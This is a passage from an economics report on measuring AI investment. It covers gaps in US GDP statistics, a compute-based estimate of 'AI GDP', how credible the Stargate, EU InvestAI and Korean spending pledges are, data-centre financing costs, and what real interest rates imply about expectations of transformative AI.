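The first national estimates of AI investment will take longer, because statistical offices lack the data and the UN Statistics Division's target for countries to adopt the new rules is 2029–30. *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2026) describes the gaps in American data. The tables behind US GDP have no separate entry for AI, though they are detailed enough to list three types of powered saw blade for woodworking. Trade statistics mix AI chips with other chips. The National Science Foundation asked companies about AI research in 2019, when 2,590 reported some spending, but it has not asked consistently since. Adding AI questions to official surveys would take many years.

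A satellite account could come sooner. This is a separate set of tables that uses the same methods as GDP but groups an activity spread across many industries. The BEA already publishes satellite accounts for tourism and the digital economy. An AI account would need outside data, such as chip makers' financial reports. Highfill and colleagues note that statisticians would still have to decide whether to include data centre construction.

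The official figures will probably be far below the OECD's €257 billion because they will leave out most of the pay, training and branding that Fonteneau and colleagues include. A lower figure in 2030 would therefore not mean that investment had fallen.

### Starting from electricity

Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate American AI activity from the computing behind it, which avoids the problem of industry categories. They convert the electricity that AI data centres use into hours of operation for each type of chip, then multiply those hours by the chip's hourly rental price.

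| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of AI computing | $36.9 billion | $90.5 billion | $219.2 billion |
| Computing capacity, in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip | 1.1 million | 3.4 million | 10.7 million |

This method doesn't rely on patent data, and it includes computing that companies such as Google and Meta do on their own machines. A separate estimate from chip sales gives broadly similar results. But the dollar values are what the computing would have cost to rent, and Korinek and McKelvey assume the rent for each type of chip stayed the same. They also have little evidence of how companies use the computing, so they assume half goes to developing models and half to running them for users.

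From this they calculate "AI GDP", the value that the AI sector adds to the economy. They treat the sector as a separate economy that imports electricity, workers and chips from the human economy. In 2025 the sector produced $109.6 billion of model development and $164.4 billion of AI services. Subtracting $23.2 billion for electricity and labour leaves about $251 billion, close to the revenue of America's scheduled airlines.

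Only $109.6 billion of the $251 billion, the part for model development, counts as investment in this framework. The services are current output, and chips and data centres add nothing to AI GDP when companies install them, because the island imports them. The $251 billion is therefore not comparable with the technology companies' capital expenditure or with the OECD's estimate for the EU.

Korinek and McKelvey find that quality-adjusted AI GDP grew by more than 2,500% in both 2024 and 2025. The price of AI output at a given level of test performance fell by about 97% a year. But answers became 2.2 times as long each year, so the effective price fell by only about 94%. A dollar therefore bought roughly 16 times as much AI output as the year before.

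AI GDP in 2025 comes to $31 trillion at 2023 prices, about as much as the entire US economy. Nobody would have bought that much AI at those prices, so the figure is a poor measure of what AI was worth to its users. Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that the link between test scores and economic value is uncertain. They calculate that the quality gains could have added at most 2 percentage points to real US GDP in 2024 and 4 points in 2025, if they had passed fully into final goods and services. They don't claim that official GDP is currently missing that much.

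### How much of American growth is AI?

In American GDP, a new data centre's building counts as investment in structures, its servers as investment in computer equipment, and its software as investment in intellectual property. None of these categories separates AI from other technology, so economists estimating AI's contribution to growth have to choose which categories to include. Their estimates for similar periods range from about an eighth of growth to nearly all of it.

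The highest estimate is from the Harvard economist Jason Furman, whom Carpinelli and colleagues quote as saying that information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of the increase in demand in the first half of 2025. After subtracting technology imports, Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that technology investment contributed about 20% of growth over the first nine months of the year. Pantheon, a forecasting firm that Fortune (2026) quotes, attributes 12% of growth over the same period to AI-related sectors (0.3 of 2.5 percentage points).

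These estimates partly measure different things. Furman's 92% measures where the growth in demand came from, including demand for servers made in Mexico or Vietnam, while the 20% measures how much technology investment added to American production. Neither isolates AI, since both include ordinary software and office computers.

Carpinelli and colleagues also measure AI's contribution to growth by adding up the income that technology industries produced in the United States. The result is about 40% of growth in the first half of 2025, because it includes sales of cloud and AI services as well as investment. It also includes a lot of computer work unrelated to AI, so 40% is too high for AI alone.

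Expressing a contribution as a percentage of total growth is also unstable when growth is low, and it makes no sense when growth is negative, as in the first quarter of 2025, when the US economy shrank at an annual rate of 0.6%. Percentage points are safer. In the second and third quarters, technology investment net of imports contributed 0.6 and 0.2 percentage points to growth, while household consumption contributed 1.7 and 2.4.

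AI spending's contribution to US economic growth, after subtracting imports, varies widely from quarter to quarter. In the last three months of 2025, AI-related spending added about 0.75 percentage points, but net imports of AI equipment subtracted 0.61, according to Axios' report on research by Soto and colleagues. That left 0.14 points, compared with 0.73 in the following quarter. AI-related products made up 23% of American imports in 2025, up from 15% in 2023. In the second quarter of 2026, the economy grew at a rate of 1.5%. Imports of all kinds subtracted 1.5 points from that quarter's growth, partly because of a surge in chips and other AI equipment, according to Business Report's *US GDP growth slows to 1.5% in second quarter*.

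Subtracting imports from AI investment can make AI's contribution look too small, because some imported computers are ordinary laptops. Carpinelli and colleagues add that the accounts may record some AI servers as running costs and may miss part of the income that American chip designers earn from chips made abroad.

None of these calculations shows how fast the economy would have grown without AI. Fortune reported that American investment in computer and communications equipment rose by 61% in the last quarter of 2025, while investment in other equipment fell by 17%. If data centres were taking money or electricians from other projects, AI added less to growth than the accounts suggest. It could also have added more, since the people who build data centres spend their wages elsewhere in the economy.

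## Pledges, and when they count as commitment

The largest national AI investment figures are amounts that a government or company says it will spend over several years. Within seven weeks in early 2025, OpenAI and its partners, the European Commission and the Chinese government each announced a plan worth more than $100 billion. By December 2026, enough time had passed to check what followed.

### What makes a promise credible

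The economist Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) treats commitment as a way of binding oneself. People believe a promise if they can see that whoever made it would lose by breaking it. One of the book's examples is a company's legal "right" to be sued. Few people would lend to a company they couldn't sue, so the company needs this right to make promises that others will rely on.

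Spending can also bind a company if it can't get the money back. In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck point out that a company making such an irreversible investment gives up the option of waiting for better information. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion, and in a year it will be clear whether it is worth $16 billion or $6 billion, with equal odds. Building now gives an expected profit of $1 billion. Waiting, and building only if the news is good, gives $3 billion, ignoring interest and the year's lost income. A company that builds now must therefore expect delay to be expensive, perhaps because rivals would take its customers. A company that only announces the data centre can still wait, so the announcement is much weaker evidence of what it expects.

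Combining the two ideas gives a rough measure of how firm a plan is. A company does better to finish a project than to drop it if

V ≥ K − S + R − P

where V is what the finished project would be worth, K its full cost, S the money already spent, R what the company could recover by selling the unfinished work, and P the penalty for withdrawing. If the company has spent and signed nothing, it will drop the $10 billion data centre as soon as the expected value falls below $10 billion. If it has spent $4 billion, could recover $1 billion and would owe a $2 billion penalty, it will finish unless the value falls below $5 billion.

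For an AI pledge, this suggests five questions:

1. Is the money new, or does it come from an existing budget?
2. Who is bound? The politician who announces a sum may not control it.
3. Over what period will the money be spent?
4. How much of it has already been spent?
5. What would withdrawal cost?

The period alone changes the ranking:

| Pledge | Headline sum | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
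| Stargate, January 2025 | $500 billion | Four years | $125 billion |
| InvestAI (EU), February 2025 | €200 billion | Five years for €150 billion of it | €40 billion if the rest keeps the same pace |
| China's state venture fund, March 2025 | 1 trillion yuan ($138 billion) | 20 years | $7 billion |
| South Korea's science ministry, December 2026 | 9.4 trillion won (roughly $7 billion) | One year | $7 billion |

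The Chinese fund and the Korean budget come to about the same amount per year, though one headline figure is twenty times the other. The Korean money is also much more firmly committed. According to 김 (2026), in *[AI는 지금] AI 3강에 9.4조 쏟는 한국…경쟁국 전략은*, the National Assembly approved the ministry's 2027 budget on 2 December 2026, with 9.4 trillion of its 29.7 trillion won (about 32%) going to AI models, computing infrastructure and the use of AI in industry. None of this was spent in 2026, and some of it probably continues older programmes rather than being new money.

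China's planning agency said its fund would attract nearly 1 trillion yuan from local governments and private investors, so most of the money was to come from contributors who had not yet agreed to provide it. The fund also covers quantum technology and hydrogen storage. Chinese state television reported in December 2025 that three regional funds had started with more than 50 billion yuan each. Together, that is about 15% of the target. This is capital raised for the funds, and companies may not receive it for years.

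### Stargate

On 21 January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, appeared with President Donald Trump and the leaders of the cloud company Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank to promote Stargate, a $500 billion plan to build data centres (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI’s Stargate may be tech’s biggest gamble ever*). The partners said they would start deploying $100 billion immediately and invest the rest by 2029.

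The joint venture itself seems to have done very little. Gil's *OpenAI and Softbank’s $500 Billion Data Center Project Is Already Stumbling* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the venture had completed no data centre deals after six months. The Decoder's *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes* cites three people involved, who said that the venture still had no staff and was developing no data centres more than a year after the announcement.

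But other companies were building the data centres under separate deals. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) examined seven American sites in April 2026, partly with satellite images, and found activity at all of them, though in Ohio there was little more than cleared land. One site, in Abilene, Texas, was already running at about 0.6 gigawatts (GW). The planned total for the seven sites was over 9 GW. Oracle was to own the hardware at five sites and SoftBank at the other two.

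The planned capacity gives a rough estimate of spending so far. If $500 billion buys 9 or 10 GW, each gigawatt costs $50–55 billion, and the working part of Abilene represents about $30 billion, not counting spending on the unfinished sites. That is a small share of $500 billion, but most of the sites were not due for completion until late 2028. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* still listed that site as under construction, with completion expected in late 2028.

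Some of the investment was also already under way when it was announced. Construction in Abilene began in the second quarter of 2024, more than six months earlier.

OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) instead describes the pledge as a commitment to secure 10 GW in the United States by 2029, and reports that the company had already passed that mark by April 2026. This is consistent with 0.6 GW being in operation, because a company can secure capacity by signing for an unbuilt data centre. The amount of capacity secured doesn't show how much of the $500 billion had been spent.

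The same statement warns that financing and partnerships "may evolve" and praises partnerships because they "preserve optionality". This is the option to wait that Dixit and Pindyck describe, and OpenAI has used it. It dropped a plan to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW, and Microsoft arranged to use the adjacent 0.9 GW site instead. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has effectively abandoned first-party Stargate data centers*, which draws on the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI also paused a British project and let Microsoft take over its lease in Norway. OpenAI blamed the British pause on regulation and energy costs, but the British AI minister replied that only OpenAI's financing environment had changed.

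These withdrawals have different effects on national investment totals. Texas and Norway should still get their data centres, paid for by another company, while Britain has lost the investment, at least for now.

### Leases and purchase contracts

According to the Financial Times report, OpenAI now prefers long leases to owning data centres with its partners. In August 2026 it leased a 10 GW campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank company (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). That lease alone matches OpenAI's original capacity target for the whole country.

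A signed lease is better evidence of commitment than an announcement because it identifies who must pay and gives the landlord a right to sue. Large technology companies have signed many leases. The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) reports that Bloomberg counted more than $3 trillion in commitments by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle as of late October. The total is about four times the first four companies' planned capital expenditure for 2026. But it includes energy, leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI, so it can't be compared directly with annual investment. It also doesn't show which countries will get the data centres.

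Some contracts bind more firmly than others. A tenant that no longer needs a data centre may be able to sublet it, which lowers the cost of withdrawing. A landlord who sues can also recover only what the tenant can pay. IntuitionLabs describes a five-year contract under which OpenAI will buy $300 billion of computing from Oracle, starting in 2027. That averages $60 billion a year, more than OpenAI's annualized revenue of almost $50 billion in September 2026. OpenAI can pay only if its revenue keeps growing quickly or investors keep funding it. One person involved in the data centre projects told the Financial Times that they preferred Microsoft as a tenant because it was "more creditworthy". A lease signed by Microsoft is therefore stronger evidence of future spending than the same lease signed by a less creditworthy tenant.

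Suppliers can also have trouble meeting their commitments. In September 2026 Oracle issued a force majeure notice for the New Mexico campus, a formal warning that events outside its control, in this case a possible delay in getting power, might keep it from meeting its obligations. Oracle said the project was still on schedule.

### InvestAI and the gigafactories

The European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025) announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion, including a €20 billion fund for four AI "gigafactories", which are very large data centres for training advanced models. "Mobilise" means that the Commission hoped to bring the money together, most of it from others. Fortune (2025) reports that the EU funds would "top up" €150 billion that international investors had earmarked for Europe over five years, which left €50 billion of the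 total. A group of more than 60 companies had announced the €150 billion the day before. The Commission's initial contribution was to come from existing programmes, such as Digital Europe and the research programme Horizon Europe.

The gigafactories are the part of InvestAI that is easiest to follow. In July 2026 the EU invited companies to bid to build up to seven of them, with a new headline figure of €30 billion. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, divides this into about €10 billion of public money and €20 billion from private investors. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), an opinion piece that cites the tender documents, sets out how firm the public part is:

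| Source | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU, current budget | €1 billion | Committed |
| Member states, first phase | At least €1 billion | Required to match the EU's share |
| EU, next budget | €4 billion | Depends on a budget not yet adopted |
| Member states, second phase | About €4 billion | Needed to match the EU's share |
| Private investors | €20 billion | Expected |

So the EU itself has committed about 3% of the headline sum. Private partners must raise the money to build each gigafactory, and the EU and member states promise to buy computing time once it is running. The EU's share is capped at 17% of the cost of the computing equipment. For a site with €3 billion of equipment, the EU would buy at most €510 million of computing time, and member states would have to buy at least as much.

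This guarantee could still be valuable to them, because a bank will lend more readily to a project with a guaranteed customer. But it means no public money for computing time can be due until a gigafactory opens. In *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), EuroHPC JU, the joint European supercomputing body that runs the tender, expected to select the winners in early 2027 and to see them begin operating within 18 months. By early December 2026 it had selected no winners, so the scheme had not yet bought any computing time.

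Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported in October that the deadline for bids had moved from 12 November to 3 December after no bids arrived. That is weak evidence of a lack of interest, since companies often submit large bids just before a deadline. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) then moved the deadline for one of the two parts of the tender to 4 February 2027, so that member states could finish their budget procedures and submit financial commitments. Some of the governments whose money was counted in the €30 billion had evidently not yet secured it.

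### What happened to Europe's earlier targets

The EU has a longer record with smaller targets, which the European Court of Auditors examined in its special report 08/2024. The target for public and private investment together was €20 billion in total for 2018–20, then €20 billion a year from 2021. The Commission's own part was €1.5 billion for 2018–20 and €1 billion a year from 2021 to 2027.

The Commission almost reached its €1.5 billion target, according to Science|Business's *EU missed artificial intelligence targets due to Horizon Europe delay, auditors find* (2024). Over 2021–22 it fell €600 million short of a €2 billion target because Horizon Europe started late, which implies it reached about €1.4 billion, or 70% of the target. Nobody had clearly committed to the much larger target of €20 billion a year, because the plans didn't specify how much each member state would contribute.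 The auditors found that the EU therefore had no overview of progress, and that the Commission had no proper system for monitoring how the investments performed. They cite estimates that the gap in AI investment between the EU and the United States more than doubled between 2018 and 2020, to over €10 billion.

They also looked at what the EU's research money had produced. AI projects led to an average of 0.65 patent applications per €10 million, compared with 0.87 for the research programme as a whole. One cybersecurity project expanded its plan for using the results from eight pages to 117 but brought nothing to market.

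In its published reply, the European Commission gave a much higher figure, more than €3 billion for 2021–22. It described this money as "allocated" to AI research and development in one place and as "mobilised in the calls for proposals" in another. A call for proposals invites researchers to apply for funding, so its budget is set before any grant is signed. That could explain part of the gap with the auditors' figure. The Commission had also begun to label AI content throughout Horizon Europe in more detail, which could raise the total without any extra spending.

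A similar disagreement arose over the European Innovation Council, an EU body that funds start-ups. The auditors judged it by the equity it had paid out by the end of 2022. The Commission responded by citing more than €440 million for 2021–23, which combined committed grants with "proposed investments". Science|Business then reported that the council had "pumped" €440 million into companies, treating proposed investments as money already paid.

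The Commission agreed to update its investment targets. It rejected a new framework for tagging and tracking financial support for AI as too costly and burdensome, and refused to set AI-specific performance targets, arguing that the technology changes too fast. It pointed to a monitoring project it had begun with the OECD in 2023, which should eventually give a better picture of total investment but won't link announced funding to actual payments.

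### The American $32 billion

In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an independent body created by Congress, made a non-binding recommendation that the US government double its non-defence spending on AI research every year, from $2 billion in fiscal year 2022 to $32 billion in fiscal year 2026.

The size of the shortfall depends on the measure. The agencies requested $1.8 billion for AI research in fiscal year 2023, less than half of the recommended $4 billion. Stanford HAI's broader count of grants matched the recommendation in 2023, but its 2024 total of $5.05 billion was well below the recommended $8 billion. If grants had kept growing at their 2024 rate of 26%, they would have reached about $8 billion in 2026, a quarter of the amount recommended for that year.

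In May 2024 a bipartisan group of four senators called for the government to reach the same $32 billion a year as soon as possible. Someone adding up announcements could count $32 billion in 2021 and another $32 billion in 2024, though Congress had appropriated neither amount.

### How much weight a pledge can bear

Pledges matter partly because they can attract money from other investors. The Commission reports that each euro the European Innovation Council invested came with an average of €3.50 from private investors. Some of them would probably have invested anyway, so the ratio overstates how much private investment the council caused. The gigafactory guarantee has a clearer mechanism for attracting investment, because it promises future revenue to whoever builds the data centre. But it can work only if investors believe the public buyers will pay, and most of the planned public money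 depends on budgets that have not been adopted.

Pledges also show priorities, especially when the money could clearly have been spent on something else. South Korea's decision to give AI 32% of its science ministry's budget is informative because that money can't go to other research. InvestAI is weaker evidence of how the EU ranks AI against other needs, since most of the €200 billion belongs to private investors.

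The main objections to counting pledges as commitment are that they are easy to make and that they overlap. Horizon Europe and Digital Europe fund the Commission's target of €1 billion a year for AI. They also supply an estimated €500 million for generative AI in a package from January 2024, and they were to supply part of the Commission's initial money for InvestAI. Adding the three announcements together could count the same euros up to three times. The €20 billion gigafactory plan of 2025 and the €30 billion plan of 2026 are also the same programme, which grew from four sites to seven.

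Stargate shows that an announcement can still be informative about what will be built. Companies are building most of the promised sites, even though the joint venture that promised them barely exists. But in 2025 an outsider could not have predicted from the announcement alone that construction would go ahead in Texas and that the later British project would stall. The contracts and the tenants' finances were better evidence. For the gigafactories, an analyst should start from the EU's €1 billion and add each member state's share only when its government has committed the money.

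## The cost of capital

The cost of capital is the yearly return that lenders and shareholders require. A data centre that is worth building when they require 4% may not be worth building when they require 8%. The cost of capital therefore affects how much a country invests in AI, and it also makes investment totals harder to interpret. A country can spend heavily because its investors expect a lot from AI, or just because its cost of capital is low.

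Companies raise money as debt or equity. On debt, a company owes interest whether or not it does well. Equity comes from shareholders, who get whatever remains after the company has paid everyone else, so they carry more of the risk and usually require a higher return. The weighted average cost of capital (WACC) combines the two:

WACC = (E/V) × rₑ + (D/V) × r_d × (1 − t)

Here E is equity, D is debt, V is their sum, rₑ and r_d are the returns that shareholders and lenders require, and t is the tax rate on profits. The formula includes tax because companies can usually deduct interest from their taxable profit. Suppose a data centre company raises $60 million from shareholders who require 12%, borrows $40 million at 6% and pays tax at 25%. Equity adds 7.2 percentage points and debt adds 1.8, so the WACC is 9%.

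The formula overstates the saving from debt if rates are held fixed. If the company borrowed $80 million at the same rates, its WACC would fall to 6%, but most of that saving would disappear once rates adjusted. Lenders would charge more with so little of the shareholders' money at stake, and shareholders would want a higher return because a bad year could wipe them out.

### The yearly cost of chips and buildings

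Dale Jorgenson's *Capital Theory and Investment Behavior* (1963) treats a company that owns a machine as if it rented the machine from itself. The rent is the user cost of capital. Without taxes, which Robert Hall and Jorgenson used the same approach to study in 1967, it is

user cost = p × (r + δ)

where p is the price of the asset, r the required return and δ the share of its value that it loses each year. Take chips that lose 30% a year and a building that loses 3%:

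| Yearly cost per $100 of assets | Required return 8% | Required return 4% | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | $38 | $34 | 11% |
| Building | $11 | $7 | 36% |

The saving is $4 in both cases, but for chips it is small compared with the $30 they lose in value. Cheaper capital therefore lowers the cost of buildings and power plants by a much larger percentage than the cost of chips. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) uses the rule of thumb that the building makes up a quarter of a data centre's cost and the equipment three quarters. On that split, halving the required return lowers the yearly cost of a data centre from about $31 to $27 per $100, or 13%.

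A government that wants more chips would do better to pay part of their price. A 10% grant lowers the yearly cost of chips from $38 to $34.20, almost as much as halving the required return would. The same grant for the building saves only $1.10 a year.

### Equal spending, different expectations

Suppose two countries each spend $10 billion on data centre buildings, and investors require a return of 8% in the first country and 4% in the second. Each $100 spent on buildings must then bring in at least $11 a year after running costs in the first country, and $7 in the second. If investors in both countries build everything that meets their requirement, those in the first must expect more from AI, despite equal spending. For chips, the thresholds are $38 and $34, which are proportionally much closer. Equal spending on chips is therefore better evidence of similar expectations than equal spending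 on buildings.

Required returns differ between countries. In a 2023 essay on AI and interest rates, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish report that ten-year inflation-linked government bonds yielded 1.6% in the United States at the end of 2022 and −0.2% in Britain. If a developer paid the same premium over the government's rate in both countries, financing a building would cost $1.80 less per year in Britain for each $100 of capital. Some of that gap comes from how inflation is measured, because British bonds follow a price index that usually rises faster than the American one.

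Interest rates can also be high because lenders fear they won't be repaid. This happened in Greece, which stands out in the same essay's data on 39 countries for having high rates during an economic depression.

Governments can lower the cost of capital. If a state bank lends a developer the full price of a building at 3%, when private investors would require 8%, the yearly cost falls from $11 to $6 per $100 of the building's price. The $5 subsidy may not appear in any AI budget, and the building counts as private investment if a private company owns it. A loan guarantee is even harder to see, since the state pays only if the borrower defaults.

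Sovereign wealth funds and China's guidance funds often buy shares instead of lending. Buying shares is a subsidy only if the fund accepts a lower return than private investors would for the same risk. Chinese government funds put $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023, but we can't tell from that total whether they subsidized the firms, because it doesn't include the return they required. The funds also serve state priorities, so they probably accepted a lower return in at least some cases. If so, their investment is weaker evidence of expected profit than the same sum from a private fund, though it is decent evidence of what the state wants.

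### From company cash to debt

The big American technology companies used to pay for data centres mostly from their own earnings. That money had a cost, since the companies could have paid it out to shareholders, but no lender had to approve the projects. Aldasoro and colleagues, writing for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), find that planned AI spending has become too large to fund mostly from earnings. By the third quarter of 2026, Meta was spending more cash than it brought in.

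Much of the borrowing is in ordinary bonds. BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) puts bond sales by the largest cloud and technology companies at over $100 billion in 2025, mostly with maturities of more than five years. That equals about a quarter of capital expenditure by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta that year. The comparison is loose because the BIS figure also includes Oracle and doesn't subtract bonds the companies repaid. The price of insurance against these companies defaulting also rose, especially for those with lower credit ratings.

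Smaller and riskier borrowers often use private credit, meaning loans from specialised funds instead of banks. Aldasoro and colleagues find that AI companies owed these funds over $200 billion, almost 8% of all private credit loans, a share that was once less than 1%. They estimate this debt could reach $300–600 billion by 2030. Their definition of an AI company includes "big data" and cloud companies, so some of the debt has little to do with AI.

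These loans cost an average of 6.2 percentage points more than the benchmark rate, compared with 6.1 points for other borrowers. That premium is more than three times the gap between American and British government yields in 2022, so the type of borrower can affect the cost of a loan more than the country does. The average loan runs for 4.7 years. After that time, a building that loses 3% of its value a year is worth 87% of its purchase price, but chips that lose 30% a year are worth about 19%, so a lender who relies on chips as security needs to be repaid early.

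Lenders charge AI companies about the same rates as other borrowers, which suggests average risk, while shareholders are paying for exceptional profits. Aldasoro and colleagues conclude that either lenders are underestimating the risk or shareholders are overestimating the profits. But both groups could be right, because a lender gets only the agreed interest however well the company does. A start-up with a fair chance of enormous success and a fair chance of bankruptcy can therefore deserve both a high share price and an ordinary loan rate.

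Some of the debt is hard to find in technology companies' accounts because it belongs to part-owned ventures that lease data centres to them, such as Meta's ventures in Louisiana and Texas. The BIS calls this "shadow borrowing". The technology company owes rent for years and may have guaranteed some of the debt, but most of the loan stays off its balance sheet. In a later report, summarised by Quartz (2026), the BIS warned that borrowers might pledge the same asset as security more than once.

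Companies may also borrow heavily without expecting the whole industry to do well. PYMNTS's *BIS Warns That AI Debt Could Turn Boom to Bust* reports a July 2026 study by the BIS economist Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul, who models the boom as a contest for a few dominant positions. In the model, each company commits too much money, and the race to commit early through debt makes an eventual bust worse. If he is right, the companies' combined spending overstates what they together expect to earn, because each can have a sensible reason to compete for a position that only a few will win.

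### Interest rates as a forecast

The cost of capital may also reflect what investors expect from AI. The relevant rate is the real interest rate, which is what a lender earns after inflation. It is easy to observe in the United States because the Treasury sells bonds called TIPS, whose payments rise with consumer prices.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, developed their essay's argument into an academic paper. They define transformative AI as AI that either raises world economic growth above 30% a year or drives humanity extinct. In outline, they argue as follows:

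1. If investors expected transformative AI soon, they would expect to be either much richer or dead.
2. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, because extra money will mean little to them later. People who expect to be dead have no reason to save at all.
3. When people save less and borrow more, real interest rates rise.
4. Bond markets are good at gathering what investors know and believe.
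5. Long-term real interest rates are low.
6. So investors do not expect transformative AI within the next few decades.

The economics behind the first three steps is a standard equation called the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate, g is the growth rate, and σ measures how much people dislike uneven consumption over time. ρ is how much they discount the future, including the chance that they won't live to see it. With σ = 1 and ρ = 1%, growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. A 1% annual chance of human extinction raises ρ, and therefore r, by about one percentage point.

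Step 5 was clearly true in January 2023, when the essay appeared. The American 30-year real rate had averaged 0.7% over 2022, and Britain had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at −2.4% in autumn 2021. Chow and colleagues allow that bond markets may be wrong, and point out that anyone who knows better could then borrow cheaply or bet on rising rates.

The link between growth and interest rates has some support in data. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real interest rates were followed by faster growth over the next ten years, though the periods overlap and the countries' economies move together. Chow and colleagues find a similar link using inflation forecasts from 89 countries. For the risk of death, they rely on studies of individuals. People in Malawi saved more after a new AIDS therapy raised their life expectancy, and people who learned early that they carried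 the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. People do plan around how long they expect to live, but none of this evidence comes from growth near 30% or a threat to everyone at once.

### Objections

Marginal Revolution's *How will artificial intelligence affect real interest rates?* (2023) doubts that owners of capital will capture most of the gains from AI, and asks whether Gutenberg was a billionaire. This is a good objection to the claim that AI raises rates by making investment more profitable. It is a weaker objection to steps 1–3, which require only that savers expect to be richer, from any source.

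A related worry is that AI might enrich only a few shareholders and threaten everyone else's wages, which would give most people a reason to save more. Chow and colleagues reply that wealthy investors' expectations matter most because those investors have the most influence on bond prices. That is a fair reply for stocks, but the people who get rich from AI may not be the people who buy government bonds.

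Growth could also bring new things to buy. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Someone who expects a cure for ageing in 2045 might save a lot to afford it, even if she expects to be richer by then.

An investor who is sure that AI will kill everyone in fifteen years can profit from betting on it only if other investors come to agree well before then, because nobody can collect after extinction. This makes step 4 weaker for extinction than for growth.

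To my mind the most serious problem is that investors may think transformative AI possible without thinking it likely. 

Suppose a bond pays everything at maturity, and there is a 10% chance that by then AI has either killed its owner or made her so rich that the money means nothing to her. The bond is worth about 10% less today, and its yield rises just enough to spread that loss over the bond's life:

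| Chance before the bond matures | Added to a 10-year real yield | Added to a 30-year real yield |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 25% | 2.9 points | 1.0 point |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |

If investors saw a 50% chance of transformative AI within ten years, the effect on bond prices would be hard to miss, but the effect of a 10% chance within thirty years would be too small to distinguish from everything else that moves those prices.

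### Rates are no longer low

Step 5 has weakened since 2023. The American ten-year real yield was 2.91% on 2 December 2026 (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026), more than a point higher than a year earlier (Enna, *10-year TIPS reopening auction gets real yield of 1.843% to lukewarm demand*, 2025). *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) shows that the rise in ten-year yields between February and September 2026 came mostly from real rates and little from expected inflation. The 30-year real yield reached 3.05% in mid-July, the highest since the Treasury brought these bonds back in 2010 (Advisor Perspectives, *3% Real TIPS Yields*, 2026). It had peaked at 4.40% between 1998 and 2001, when few such bonds existed.

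These rates are still far below 31%. In *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (Mercatus Center, 2026), an interview from March, Halperin described a 30-year real rate of 2.75% as within historical norms. He still thought investors were not expecting 30% growth with any confidence, but said even 5% growth would be hard to detect in interest rates.

In the essay's historical data, a real interest rate of 1.6% is associated with later growth of 2.6%, and a rate of −0.2% with growth of 0.7%. Extending that line to today's real rate of 2.9% gives growth of about 4%, while the Ramsey rule with the values above gives 1.9%. Interest rates can therefore distinguish 30% growth from 3%, but not 4% from 2%, the range that matters for most national forecasts. *AI, Productivity, and Rates* (Klein, 2026) compares current rates with those of the 1990s productivity boom and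 argues that today's are too low if a similar boom is coming.

### Bond yields around model releases

The level of interest rates depends on many things besides AI, so *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) looks at how yields changed around each of 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. If steps 1–3 are right, an impressive release should raise long-term yields. Instead yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

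Yields move a lot anyway, so the falls could have been luck. In November 2026 the ten-year real yield rose from 2.63% to 2.91% in a week, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026). To test for luck, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years and measured how often yields changed as much around those dates as around the releases. Over a window of 15 trading days on each side of a release, the probability of a change that large by chance was about 4%, after correcting for the number of bonds they tested. Over 30 days on each side it was 13%, which is not convincing.

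They then split the releases using Metaculus, a forecasting website. The median forecast date for general AI moved closer around the time of 17 releases and further away around the time of the other 13. The falls in yields were concentrated in the first group, where the corrected probabilities were 0.7% and 4%. Yields did not clearly rise in the second group. The result remains statistically significant when any single release is removed, but not when certain sets of two or three are removed. An earlier version by Andrews and Farboodi found that yields fell around releases in 2023–24, and the pattern had the same direction in 2025.

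Taken literally, the simplest economic model implies that each release lowered expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of extinction or limitless abundance by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the second figure adds up to 2.9 points, so investors would have had to start with a yearly chance of at least 2.9%, or about 26% over ten years, when the ten-year real yield was only about 1.6%. That is hard to believe, and Andrews and Farboodi look for other explanations.

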